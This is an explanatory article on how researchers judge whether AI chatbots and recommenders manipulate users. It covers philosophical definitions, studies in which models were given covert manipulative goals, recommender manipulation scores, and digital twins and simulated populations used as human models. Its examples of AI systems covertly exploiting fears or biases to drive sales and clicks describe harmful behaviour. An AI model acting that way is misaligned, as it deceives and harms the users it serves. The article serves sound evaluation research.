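# Digital twins of individuals and simulated populations as human models for judging AI manipulation

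## Why judging manipulation requires a model of the person influenced

In research on manipulation by AI systems, a human model is whatever a definition or test uses to predict how a person would respond to the system. It can be as simple as the assumption that people choose what is best for them. It can also be a language model that imitates a real person based on their interviews and survey answers, commonly called a digital twin. Other human models reproduce the range of responses in a whole population. People who say that a chatbot manipulated its user usually rely on a human model, stated or not, because the text of a conversation alone seldom shows whether manipulation occurred.

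Suppose a chatbot that sells illness insurance truthfully tells two users that a serious illness can wipe out a family's savings. One is a freelance translator with two children and no sick pay or illness insurance. She had never considered the risk, so she compares three policies and buys the chatbot's. The other is a teacher whose employer already insures him well. His father died in the spring, and he has told the chatbot that he lies awake worrying about his own heart. He buys the same policy within minutes to relieve that worry. The chatbot's statement gave the translator a fact relevant to her choice, but it influenced the teacher through a fear that had little to do with whether he needed the policy. Someone who read only the chatbot's side of the two conversations could not detect this difference.

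### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, offers someone reasons to weigh and then accept or reject. Coercion takes away every acceptable option but one, as when an employer threatens to sack anyone who will not work late. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that in both cases the target generally knows what is happening, and defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the target decides. The influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by considering what had influenced them.

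So the teacher's case depends partly on what he noticed. If he saw that the chatbot was exploiting his grief and bought the policy anyway, the hidden-influence account implies that he acted on bad reasons but was not manipulated. Many people will find that too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as obvious tactics that people still call manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, but that seems a strained description of a teenager nagging for a new phone.

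In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to make someone fall short of certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. One of his examples is close to the insurance case. Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. The reminder may be true, but it is irrelevant to the holidays. Noggle has since widened his view to cover pressure, which he thinks works when the target gives in against their better judgement.

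In deciding whose ideals count, Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own standard, and the influencer's opinion of what would be ideal for the target. He chooses the influencer's opinion, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the theory influencer-centered. Noggle argues that lying works the same way, since a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, whether or not it is true. A rule against manipulation also makes little sense unless the influencer can tell whether they are breaking it.

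Neither reason carries over well to a chatbot. It is unclear whether a language model has any opinion about how a user ought to feel, and the people who want to know whether it manipulated someone (developers, regulators, the user's family) have to judge it from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever one sells more. It could settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person used them, though nobody intended them. For an outside judge of such a system, the target's own standard, which Noggle rejected, looks more workable, and applying it requires knowledge of the target. Even Noggle's preferred standard requires some knowledge of how the target is seen by the influencer. To decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, the judge must know how much anger Smith thinks is fitting,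 how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what Smith expects his words to do.

### Four elements of a definition for AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found four elements in them: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its training reward, as it would for a chatbot rewarded for completed sales. Intent means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and their use of the term makes no claim about machine minds. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they believe, want or do. The paper adopts a comparative definition of harm, in which an action harms someone if that person would have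 been better off, on balance, without it.

Incentive and intent are mostly facts about the system and its training. The insurance chatbot has the same incentive to sell to the translator as to the teacher, although its intent might differ if it chose the sentence for the teacher because of what he had said about his father. Covertness and harm depend on the user. The policy protects the translator, whereas the teacher pays for cover he already has, and they may differ in how much they understood of what the chatbot was doing. Asking them does not fully settle how covert or harmful the influence was. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that the question itself can lead them to agree that the system influenced them.

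Some theorists would drop harm from the definition of manipulation. Someone might use a guilt trip to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner, and this still looks like manipulation even though the friend would be better off. An evaluator who drops harm for this reason would still have to use covertness or Noggle's ideals, and both require facts about the user.

Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript may not show how much the conversation influenced the user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro talk with people about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they told the model to pursue a covert goal with manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a covert goal without telling it to use such tactics, and told it not to deceive. A second language model searched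 the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and found at least one in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instruction and in 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about a policy or got them to agree to sign a petition.

That study's measure of belief change doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation, so ordinary argument may have caused most of the change in both conditions. Still, the number of tactics was a poor guide to their effect. It would also be a poor guide to the effect of the insurance sentence, which is an appeal to fear in both conversations or in neither. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation dyadic because it succeeds only if a person changes their view.

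### The counterfactual response

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe manipulation as an attempt to change how someone would have behaved without the manipulator's interventions. They also call it a "success concept". Examining the speaker is enough to establish whether they lied, but establishing whether they deceived or manipulated someone requires examining what happened to the target. On both points, judging manipulation depends on the counterfactual response, meaning what the person would have believed or done had the AI system acted differently.

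If the chatbot had explained what each user's existing cover pays for and suggested a night's sleep before deciding, instead of making a sales pitch, the translator would presumably still have bought the policy and the teacher would not. Comparing the pitch with silence would miss this difference, because neither would have bought the policy without the pitch. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, has a similar standard in mind when he writes that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter lucidly and without error. Formal scores of manipulation are attempts to quantify such comparisons.

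How a person would have responded under other conditions is evidence about whether they were manipulated, but theorists can agree on that response and still disagree about whether it was manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine a lover of martinis who admits that he ought not to spend the evening drinking. His friends secretly arrange for him to see true articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays sober. He would stand by that choice after careful thought. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing, but on Noggle's account it is not, because the friends were trying to move him towards his ideals. Susser and colleagues also allow that a person can be manipulated and still do what they would have done anyway.

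Predicting any of these responses requires a realistic model of how people decide. People have limited attention, memory and time, and they have predictable biases, a condition usually called bounded rationality. An irrelevant number can shift people's estimates towards it, and they give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind. There is also some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, though the risk is the same. A human model that reasoned perfectly would respond identically to both descriptions, so a test built on it would never detect manipulation by framing. But the test also has to predict what the patient would choose on reflection, with the bias corrected. That prediction is much harder to check, because people rarely make the same decision both quickly and after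 careful thought.

The judgment also depends on what the AI's influence is compared with. If the comparison is with the user's state before the conversation, every change looks suspect, including the changes a news service makes by informing its readers. Carroll and colleagues ask what the absence of a social media recommender would mean: random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Experimenters face the same choice. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with information cards that themselves favoured one side. On health questions, the version with no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did, but it might well have looked persuasive if compared with no information at all.

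### The limits of testing real people

Researchers study manipulation by recruiting people and observing what they do, and a human model that nobody has checked against such experiments deserves little trust. But researchers cannot run a new experiment for every system, user and suspicious sentence. Akbulut and colleagues needed nine studies and 10,101 participants to assess one model in three countries. The results also generalized poorly between countries, since participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

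Ethical limits on experiments narrow the evidence further. Akbulut and colleagues hold that researchers may not inflict real harm on participants, so they invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities in their study and put only small bonuses at stake. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people that used hypothetical dilemmas and screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. These precautions are sensible, but they would also tend to exclude someone like the grieving teacher.

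Even with more money and a more permissive ethics board, researchers could not observe how the same person would respond to each of two versions of a conversation, because whoever begins the second has already had the first. In emotional dilemmas set by Sabour and colleagues, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden manipulative goal, and in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral one. Because participants were randomly assigned to an agent, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the manipulative agent. But the figures do not identify the people it influenced. If everyone who switched after the neutral conversation would also have switched after the manipulative one, about three in ten of the harmful switches in the manipulated group would have happened anyway, and the data do not show which ones.

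A simulated user is a language model that plays the person in a conversation with an AI system. It is cheap and spares human participants, and a tester can erase the conversation and run it again with one sentence changed. But it may not react as a person would. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. Sabour and colleagues object that role-played users lack the beliefs, emotions and sense of consequences that shift in a real user during a conversation.

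### Two kinds of human model

A simulated user can represent a particular person or no one in particular. An individual twin is a language model that researchers give one real person's interview, survey answers or records and ask to respond as that person. A twin of the teacher could draw on his father's death, his sleeplessness and his existing insurance. A tester could run the sales conversation with and without the frightening sentence and compare what the twin does. The aim is to judge whether this chatbot, in this conversation, got the teacher to do something he would otherwise have declined. That judgment is only as reliable as the match between the twin and the teacher, so a twin that merely answered as a typical teacher of his age would be no use.

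A population simulator is a model meant to reproduce the spread of responses in a group, with no simulated user representing a particular real person. It might consist of many simulated users talking with the chatbot, or predict the distribution of answers directly. It is suited to questions about a product, such as how many of a thousand buyers the sentence would push into cover they do not need. Susser and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that affect most people to some degree, such as the pull of an irrelevant number, from those specific to one person's fears, hopes and circumstances. A population simulator can be accurate about the common weaknesses, and even about how many buyers are in mourning, without containing any information an investigator could use to determine whether the teacher bought his policy out of fear.

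## How formal definitions of manipulation use a model of the user

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or search results a person sees, are easier to study than chatbots because they select from a fixed stock of items and people respond mainly by clicking or not clicking. Researchers have therefore been able to define manipulation by recommenders with formulas that include the human model as an explicit term.

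### Comparing clicks with initial preferences

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding or Manipulation* that clicks may rise either because the recommender has learned what people like or because it is exploiting their bounded rationality. To tell these cases apart, they built a test framework around a human model $M$. Given a user's current state, an item and the list containing it, $M$ returns the probability that the user clicks on the item.

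Under their definition, a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences changed during the interaction and the change earned the platform more clicks or purchases. The definition does not require intent or covertness. They also assume that a click reflects what the user prefers at that moment, so if a misleading comparison leads someone to choose a bad hotel, the framework treats the choice as a changed preference rather than a mistake.

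The test has three stages, or four in a later version that counts the collection of training data separately. In the first stage, each simulated user sees every item alone, before the recommender has shown them anything. The probability that the user clicks on an item is its initial preference score, and the $K$ items with the highest scores are the user's favourites. In the second stage, the researchers train the recommender on records of the users' clicks and let it make recommendations to the same users. In the third, they compare the resulting clicks with the initial scores.

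The comparison uses two rates. The click-through rate (CTR) is the average click probability over the $N$ items in a list $D$. The favourite click-through ratio (FCTR) is the share of expected clicks that go to the set of favourites, $F$. For a user in state $u$:

$$\mathrm{CTR}_D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(u,d_i,D),\qquad \mathrm{FCTR}_D=\frac{\sum_{d_i\in F} M(u,d_i,D)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(u,d_i,D)}$$

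The Manipulation Score compares both rates with their values under an unbiased ranking of the same items, marked $U$:

$$\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{\mathrm{FCTR}_U-\mathrm{FCTR}_D}{\mathrm{FCTR}_U+\mathrm{FCTR}_D},0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{\mathrm{CTR}_D-\mathrm{CTR}_U}{\mathrm{CTR}_U+\mathrm{CTR}_D},0\right\}\right)$$

In an unbiased ranking, no item is more likely to be clicked than the one above it. If several rankings qualify, the formula uses the lowest FCTR and the highest CTR among them, which favours the recommender. The score is 1 if the list's FCTR is no lower and its CTR no higher than those of the unbiased ranking, and it cannot exceed $e^2$, or about 7.4.

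Suppose a booking site shows a traveller five hotels, with the invented click probabilities below. Her two favourites are the Harbour and the Garden.

| Hotel | Shown alone | Ordered by initial score | Annexe first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.60 | 0.50 (1st) | 0.35 (4th) |
| Garden | 0.50 | 0.40 (2nd) | 0.25 (5th) |
| Station | 0.30 | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.50 (2nd) |
| Airport | 0.20 | 0.10 (4th) | 0.30 (3rd) |
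| Annexe | 0.10 | 0.05 (5th) | 0.10 (1st) |

The last column starts with the Annexe, which is shabbier and more expensive than the Station, so the Station below it looks like a bargain. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Expected clicks rise from 1.25 to 1.50 and the CTR rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so a site that optimised only for clicks would keep the decoy. But expected clicks on the favourites fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and the FCTR falls from 0.72 to 0.40. If the order by initial score is the only unbiased ranking, the Manipulation Score is $\exp(0.32/1.12+0.05/0.55)$, or about 1.46.

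Because the formula adds its two terms, either one can raise the score above 1. A list that puts the traveller's favourite hotels near the bottom and loses clicks would count as manipulative, although Zhu and colleagues say they are interested in distortions that produce a gain. A list that increased clicks on all five hotels in equal proportion would also count, even though the traveller might simply have found the order convenient.

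The Manipulation Score applies to a single list. To detect changes in taste over many rounds of recommendations, Zhu and colleagues have the simulated user score the items one at a time again after round $r$. They then compare the new ranking of favourites, $L_r$, with the initial one, $L_0$:

$$\mathrm{PS}_r=1-(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|L_{0,:d}\cap L_{r,:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of items that the two rankings have in common in their top $d$ places. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how much lower places count. This Preference Shift is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with no items in common. If only the user's first and second favourites swap places, the rankings have different items in the top place but the same items in the top $d$ places for every larger $d$, so the shift is $1-p$.

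### Results in four simulated environments

Zhu and colleagues tested recommenders in four environments. Two concern the order of items within a list, and two concern sequences of recommendations. In each pair, one environment uses hand-written rules of behaviour and the other uses a neural network trained on real click logs.

In the rule-based list environment, the simulated user compares forms of transport by travel time and price. *Understanding or Manipulation* illustrates the decoy effect with a cheap, slow option placed above a similar but worse one. This raises the CTR only from 0.256 to 0.264 but cuts the FCTR from 0.499 to 0.242.

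The second list environment uses 35,000 queries and a click model trained on web search logs. A ranker that tried every order of five results and kept the most clickable one had a CTR of 0.232 and an FCTR of 0.550, compared with 0.196 and 0.838 for an unbiased ranking. Ordinary algorithms had much milder effects. SetRank, which accounts for how items in a list affect one another, had a Manipulation Score of 1.138, while DeepFM, which rates each item separately, had 1.122. LambdaFM had the highest score of the three, 1.154, although it got fewer clicks than SetRank.

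In the rule-based sequential environment, documents on ten topics differ in a hidden quality, and better documents use up less of the user's limited time. A recommender that planned ahead steered users towards topics with better documents. It got more clicks than the unbiased recommender, and the FCTR fell from 0.669 to 0.280. The framework's definition classes this as heavy manipulation even though users were moving towards better material, and a librarian who broadened a reader's taste would score similarly.

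The last environment uses a model of players trained on logs from NetEase games. When the training data came from a recommender built to maximise clicks, algorithms that tracked each user's recent clicks outperformed versions that did not. Tracking recent clicks raised BERT4Rec's CTR from 0.457 to 0.495, while its FCTR fell from 0.695 to 0.611 and its Preference Shift rose slightly. When most of the data came from an unbiased ranker, the versions that did not track recent clicks were more manipulative. Across the experiments, algorithms generally became more manipulative as more of their training data came from a manipulative recommender. A company could therefore pass manipulation from one system to the next without anyone intending it.

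Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated in these ways, but even the environments based on real logs simulated users with click models. The results are evidence about people only if those models respond as people would to rankings that nobody in the logs saw.

The game environment also shows a weakness in Preference Shift. The click-maximising recommender produced a shift of 0.774, but the unbiased ranker, which the framework treats as non-manipulative, still produced one of 0.650. Zhu and colleagues subtract the unbiased ranker's figure when they plot the shifts, but this only partly solves the problem. If a recommender moved a user as far from the starting point as the unbiased ranker did, but in a different direction, the result would be zero.

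### Drift under a neutral recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, avoid this problem by comparing the preferences a user develops under one recommender with those the same user would have developed under another. (Micah Carroll also led the 2023 review of definitions discussed earlier.)

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item as a vector $x_t$, and they define the item's value to the user as the product $x_t^\top u_t$. They assume a known choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value and also depends on how common such items are in the list. A neural network takes the lists a user has seen and the choices they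 made, and learns to output preferences that would make the user's next choice likely.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run this model forward. The model estimates the user's current preferences, the new recommender produces a list, and the choice rule picks an item. The list and the choice then become part of the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures for the user.

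Carroll and colleagues use the term "natural preference shifts" for the changes that result when the recommender in these runs shows random items. Ideally, they would know how preferences would evolve in someone who could take in all the available content and had full control over what they came to like. No such person exists, so they use random items instead, which at least remove the recommender's ability to steer preferences.

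An appendix extends the method to estimate how a specific user would have responded to a different recommender from the start. Earlier recommendations may already have changed the user's tastes by the time anyone runs a forecast, so a second network uses later choices to estimate the user's initial preferences. The simulation then restarts from those preferences with the other recommender.

The final step is to train a recommender that keeps close to the natural drift. At each step it tries to maximise, over the long run,

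$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\pi}$ stands for the user's preferences under this recommender, $u_0$ for their initial preferences and $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$ for their preferences after natural drift. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. The recommender gains little from an item that the user values only because the recommender has changed their taste.

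Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained only to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. Adding the penalty lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the other two to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might find hard to accept.

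Those figures depend on knowing exactly how users' preferences change, which no company does. When the researchers used their learned human model to train and assess the recommenders, the model still ranked the penalised one higher. It estimated the penalised recommender's total over the three measures at 15.15 (the true total was 15.52) and the unpenalised recommender's at 7.17 (the true total was 3.36). The larger error therefore favoured the recommender that manipulated people. One likely reason is that manipulation leads users into states that are rare in the model's training data.

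### Why the baseline matters

Initial preferences make a poor baseline because any change from them then looks suspect. A recommender trained to minimise such changes would act to keep people's preferences as they were, which Carroll and colleagues say they do not want.

A random recommender allows for some change, but its neutrality depends on which items are available. On a site where most videos promote conspiracy theories, most random recommendations would too, and people's "natural" drift might well be towards believing the theories. A recommender that steered viewers towards reliable news would then incur a penalty for departing from the baseline. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, natural drift ran in the opposite direction to the changes caused by the engagement-maximising recommender. They treat the baseline as a set of changes they trust and a departure from it as a reason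 to investigate. A departure doesn't seem to justify a stronger conclusion than that.

### The common form and its four demands

Neither paper states a general definition of manipulation, but their measures mostly follow one pattern. The formula here is a synthesis of the two papers and appears in neither:

$$\text{influence}(\pi)=\Delta\big(H(s_0,\pi),\;H(s_0,\pi_0)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the system's rule for deciding what to show or say, and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy. $H$ is the human model, which predicts how a person who starts in state $s_0$ responds to a policy, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two responses. In the Manipulation Score, $\pi_0$ is the unbiased ranking, $H$ is the click model, and $\Delta$ combines the changes in CTR and FCTR. For Carroll and colleagues, $\pi_0$ can be the random recommender, and $\Delta$ is the difference in how much the user would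 value the chosen items. Preference Shift does not quite fit because it compares the user with their starting point rather than with their response to another policy.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose a general format for $H$, consisting of a user's internal state, a rule for how the system's output changes that state, and a rule for how the state produces observable behaviour. In one of their examples, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. They want such models for chatbots and self-driving cars as well as recommenders, partly so that designers can ask how a different system would have affected its users.

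A human model that is to support a judgment of manipulation has to supply four things:

- The person's initial preferences, before the system influenced them. Zhu and colleagues get these from one-item lists, Carroll and colleagues from past choices.
- The person's response to the actual influence, including any irrational part of it. If the traveller's clicks did not depend on the surrounding list, every order of the hotels would have a Manipulation Score of 1.
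- The person's response to the baseline. This response usually never happened, so there is no record of it.
- The person's judgement on reflection, meaning what they would choose with enough time, the relevant facts and their biases corrected.

Neither paper supplies the last of these, a judgement on reflection. Zhu and colleagues take each click as a true preference, which rules out such a judgement. Carroll and colleagues come closer by imagining an ideal user, but in practice they use random lists instead. Without that judgement, the formula measures influence in general. It cannot distinguish the librarian from the booking site, or the translator who bought insurance after learning of a risk from the teacher who bought it out of fear.

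### From recommendation to conversation

A chatbot can word its next message in more ways than anyone could list, so a simulated user can't score every option in advance, and there is no set of favourites and no FCTR. A tester could instead score outcomes, such as whether the user buys a policy, but the translator had no clear preference to measure because she had never considered illness insurance, and asking her about it would have raised the subject.

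The random baseline also fails for chatbots. A service that recommends videos at random would be poor but possible, while a chatbot that produces random sentences can't hold a conversation. The baseline therefore has to be another chatbot, or the same one with different instructions, and someone must decide how that baseline should behave.

Each message also depends on those before it. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ as a product over its turns. With $m_t$ for the user's message, $a_t$ for the system's reply and $h_{t-1}$ for everything said before turn $t$, it is

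$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(m_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1},m_t)$$

Each message depends on the conversation before it, so changing one reply affects every later message. If the chatbot had not mentioned ruined savings, the teacher would have written a different next message, which the transcript does not contain. A human model has to generate his messages from that point on.

A model trained on old conversations can do this badly and hide manipulation as a result. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a common practice in which developers label each complete conversation by how it went and train a simulator to play a user with that label. The label then includes the effects of the system that took part. In their example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when a system recommends it and another 20% of the time. If a system recommended the two products equally often, its records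 show a 50% success rate. A simulator that draws its labels from those records still predicts 50% for a new system that always recommends the first product, although the true rate is 80%.

Suppose a developer labelled the teacher an "anxious buyer" because a conversation had made him anxious. The simulated teacher would then tend to buy from a patient, neutral chatbot too, so his two responses would look alike and the test would detect little or no influence. The remedies Tennenholtz and colleagues propose include describing simulated users only by traits they had before the conversation, such as the teacher's grief and existing cover, and updating their state at each turn based on the conversation so far.

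Conversation changes beliefs as well as preferences. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the only beliefs that affected users' preferences were about what content they would see next. The researchers expect beliefs about the wider world to make real users harder to model. The translator wanted insurance because she had come to believe something true about her finances. A model that tracked only her preferences would show the same change in her as in someone the chatbot had misled into wanting insurance.

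These difficulties are the main argument for using language models as simulated users. A language model can answer any message and continue a conversation that no real person has had. A tester can give it someone's circumstances, then ask what it believes, whether it would buy the policy and what it would think of the purchase the next morning. It can therefore give some answer to each of the four demands, even the one about reflection. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, uses a language model to play users with specific profiles and psychological vulnerabilities. Like Sabour and colleagues, *CogManip* warns that simulated users may lack real people's emotions, and it adds that they may also lack irrationality and resistance. A simulated user could write convincing messages without having any of these traits.

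## How individual twins and population simulators are built

Builders of individual twins differ mainly in what information about the person they give the language model and how they check its answers. Population simulators do not need information about particular people, and some learn only from published statistics.

### A twin built from an interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe how they built twins of 1,052 American adults. They first used GPT-4o and have since rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5. This section describes the rebuilt twins.

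A survey firm recruited people online, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered surveys, played games for money and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round, and the 1,052 who also finished the second became the sample. The firm missed some quotas, including the one for people with no high school diploma, who made up only 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%.

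The interview script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States. Park and colleagues wanted a script written by outsiders so that they could not tailor it to the answers they planned to predict. It starts with the person's life story and later covers subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and an average of 82 follow-up questions of its own.

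One program read each question aloud and another transcribed the reply. GPT-4o then chose between a follow-up and the next scripted question, within a time limit. If someone recalled enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about particular trails. GPT-4o worked from brief notes about the person and the last 5,000 characters of the conversation, because language models can lose track of details in a long transcript. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average.

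The surveys included the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-question personality test. Participants also played five economic games, including one in which they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. These answers are used both to build the twins and to check them. The second round shows how often each person gives the same answer when asked again, which is called test-retest agreement. This is a natural benchmark for a twin, because a model can't easily predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks.

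To question a twin, the researchers prompt Opus 5.5 to answer exactly as a specific real person would. The prompt contains the person's material and up to four questions with their answer options. Opus 5.5 has not been trained on the person and keeps no memory between prompts. For the experiments, the researchers added the text the person had read and what the person had done so far. A sales conversation with the insurance chatbot could go in the same place.

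The prompt never includes the person's recorded answers to the questions the twin is asked. For the personality test, the researchers remove every answer about the trait they want to predict. They also drop 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicate interview questions, which leaves 150 for the test. Some of the remaining questions are still closely related. For example, when a twin is asked about sex before marriage, its prompt may include the person's answer about sex between young teenagers. The file on the teacher would probably contain nothing as closely related to his reaction to a sales pitch.

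An interview can reveal a person's survey answers even when it covers other subjects. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten GSS questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

### Five inputs and a trained version

Park and colleagues gave the same model five different inputs about each participant:

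- **Demographics:** a few sentences giving the person's political ideology, party, race, gender and age.
- **Persona:** a paragraph the participant wrote as if to a stranger. One describes a 20-year-old New Yorker who loves nature and lives with both parents and a younger sister.
- **Survey:** the person's answers to the GSS and the personality test, minus those to be predicted.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
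- **Survey and interview together.**

The comparison helps to measure individuation, the degree to which a twin matches its own person better than a generic or demographic guess does.

The researchers also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on examples that each paired a prompt of the kind described above with the person's real answers. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so the model never trained on the people whose answers it had to predict, though it did train on about 840 other people's answers to the same questions.

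Fine-tuning somewhat improved predictions of survey answers, but it would be hard to use for judging manipulation. To fine-tune a twin for the insurance chatbot, an evaluator would first need to record how hundreds of real people responded to that chatbot, which would remove much of the reason for using a twin.

### Twins built from questionnaires and messages

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used surveys instead of an interviewer. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. The four rounds took each person almost two and a half hours. The questions covered topics including personality, reasoning ability, anxiety, depression and attitudes to money.

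The builders turn each person's answers into a long text that lists the questions, the options and the person's choices. The text covers 412 questions and leaves out the 88 repeated ones, which are used to test the twin. Of those 88, 40 ask whether the person would buy a product at a given price, and the rest come from experiments on common biases. One of these experiments checks whether an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates, so the twin's test is directly relevant to bounded rationality.

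A questionnaire makes people easy to compare, but it covers only what its designers thought to ask. The teacher's answers might show that he is anxious without showing that his father's death has made him worry about his heart. An interview is more likely to bring that out, but only if it takes place after the death, because a twin built from an interview has no information about later events.

Existing records can be more recent and require no questions at all. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built twins of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages, comprising 12,151 conversations. They compared several ways of using the messages:

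- **Fine-tuning** trained a small model on the messages, which mostly taught it the volunteer's style.
- **Retrieval** searched the archive for passages related to each new question and put them in the prompt. A memory system did much the same with stored notes. Both were better at reproducing the volunteer's opinions.
- **Hybrids** combined a fine-tuned model with retrieval or memory, and worked best overall.

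Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the twins' replies and the real one by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile, and the twins' replies fooled them but not the volunteer's friends.

This test measures whether a twin sounds like its person, so a twin could pass it without being able to predict what the person would buy. It also used casual questions, such as whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. In automated comparisons, the twin's replies came closer to the volunteer's real ones as the researchers added older messages, but only up to about eight years' worth. Guo and colleagues suggest that messages older than that may reflect habits the volunteer no longer has.

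### From silicon samples to invented populations

The first widely used population simulators relied on personas. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real survey respondents' demographics, then asked it the questions those respondents had answered. They called the result a "silicon sample".

The method corrects for one weakness of language models, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a persona, the simulated vote share is

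$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

The model supplies the first factor, the probability that such a person votes a certain way, and the second, the share of such people in the population, comes from a representative survey. The correction works only if the model's answers for each persona are right.

Argyle and colleagues based each persona on a real respondent, but they judged the sample by its group patterns and cautioned that the method did not imply they could simulate a specific individual. Thousands of people may fit a description such as "young, conservative white man who votes Republican."

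Later methods relied less on real respondents. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) needed only the overall distribution of each demographic trait. It created each simulated respondent by drawing age, race, gender and other traits separately at random. This loses any connection between the traits, such as a tendency for older people to discuss politics more. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) used a language model to write about 10,000 life stories, then selected a set to match the make-up of a target population.

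A population simulator can also use real people's records. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a language model infer personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. For each demographic group, they chose 30 personas, asked each for the probability of every answer, and averaged the probabilities. They say they do not aim to replicate individuals, although each persona began with one person's records.

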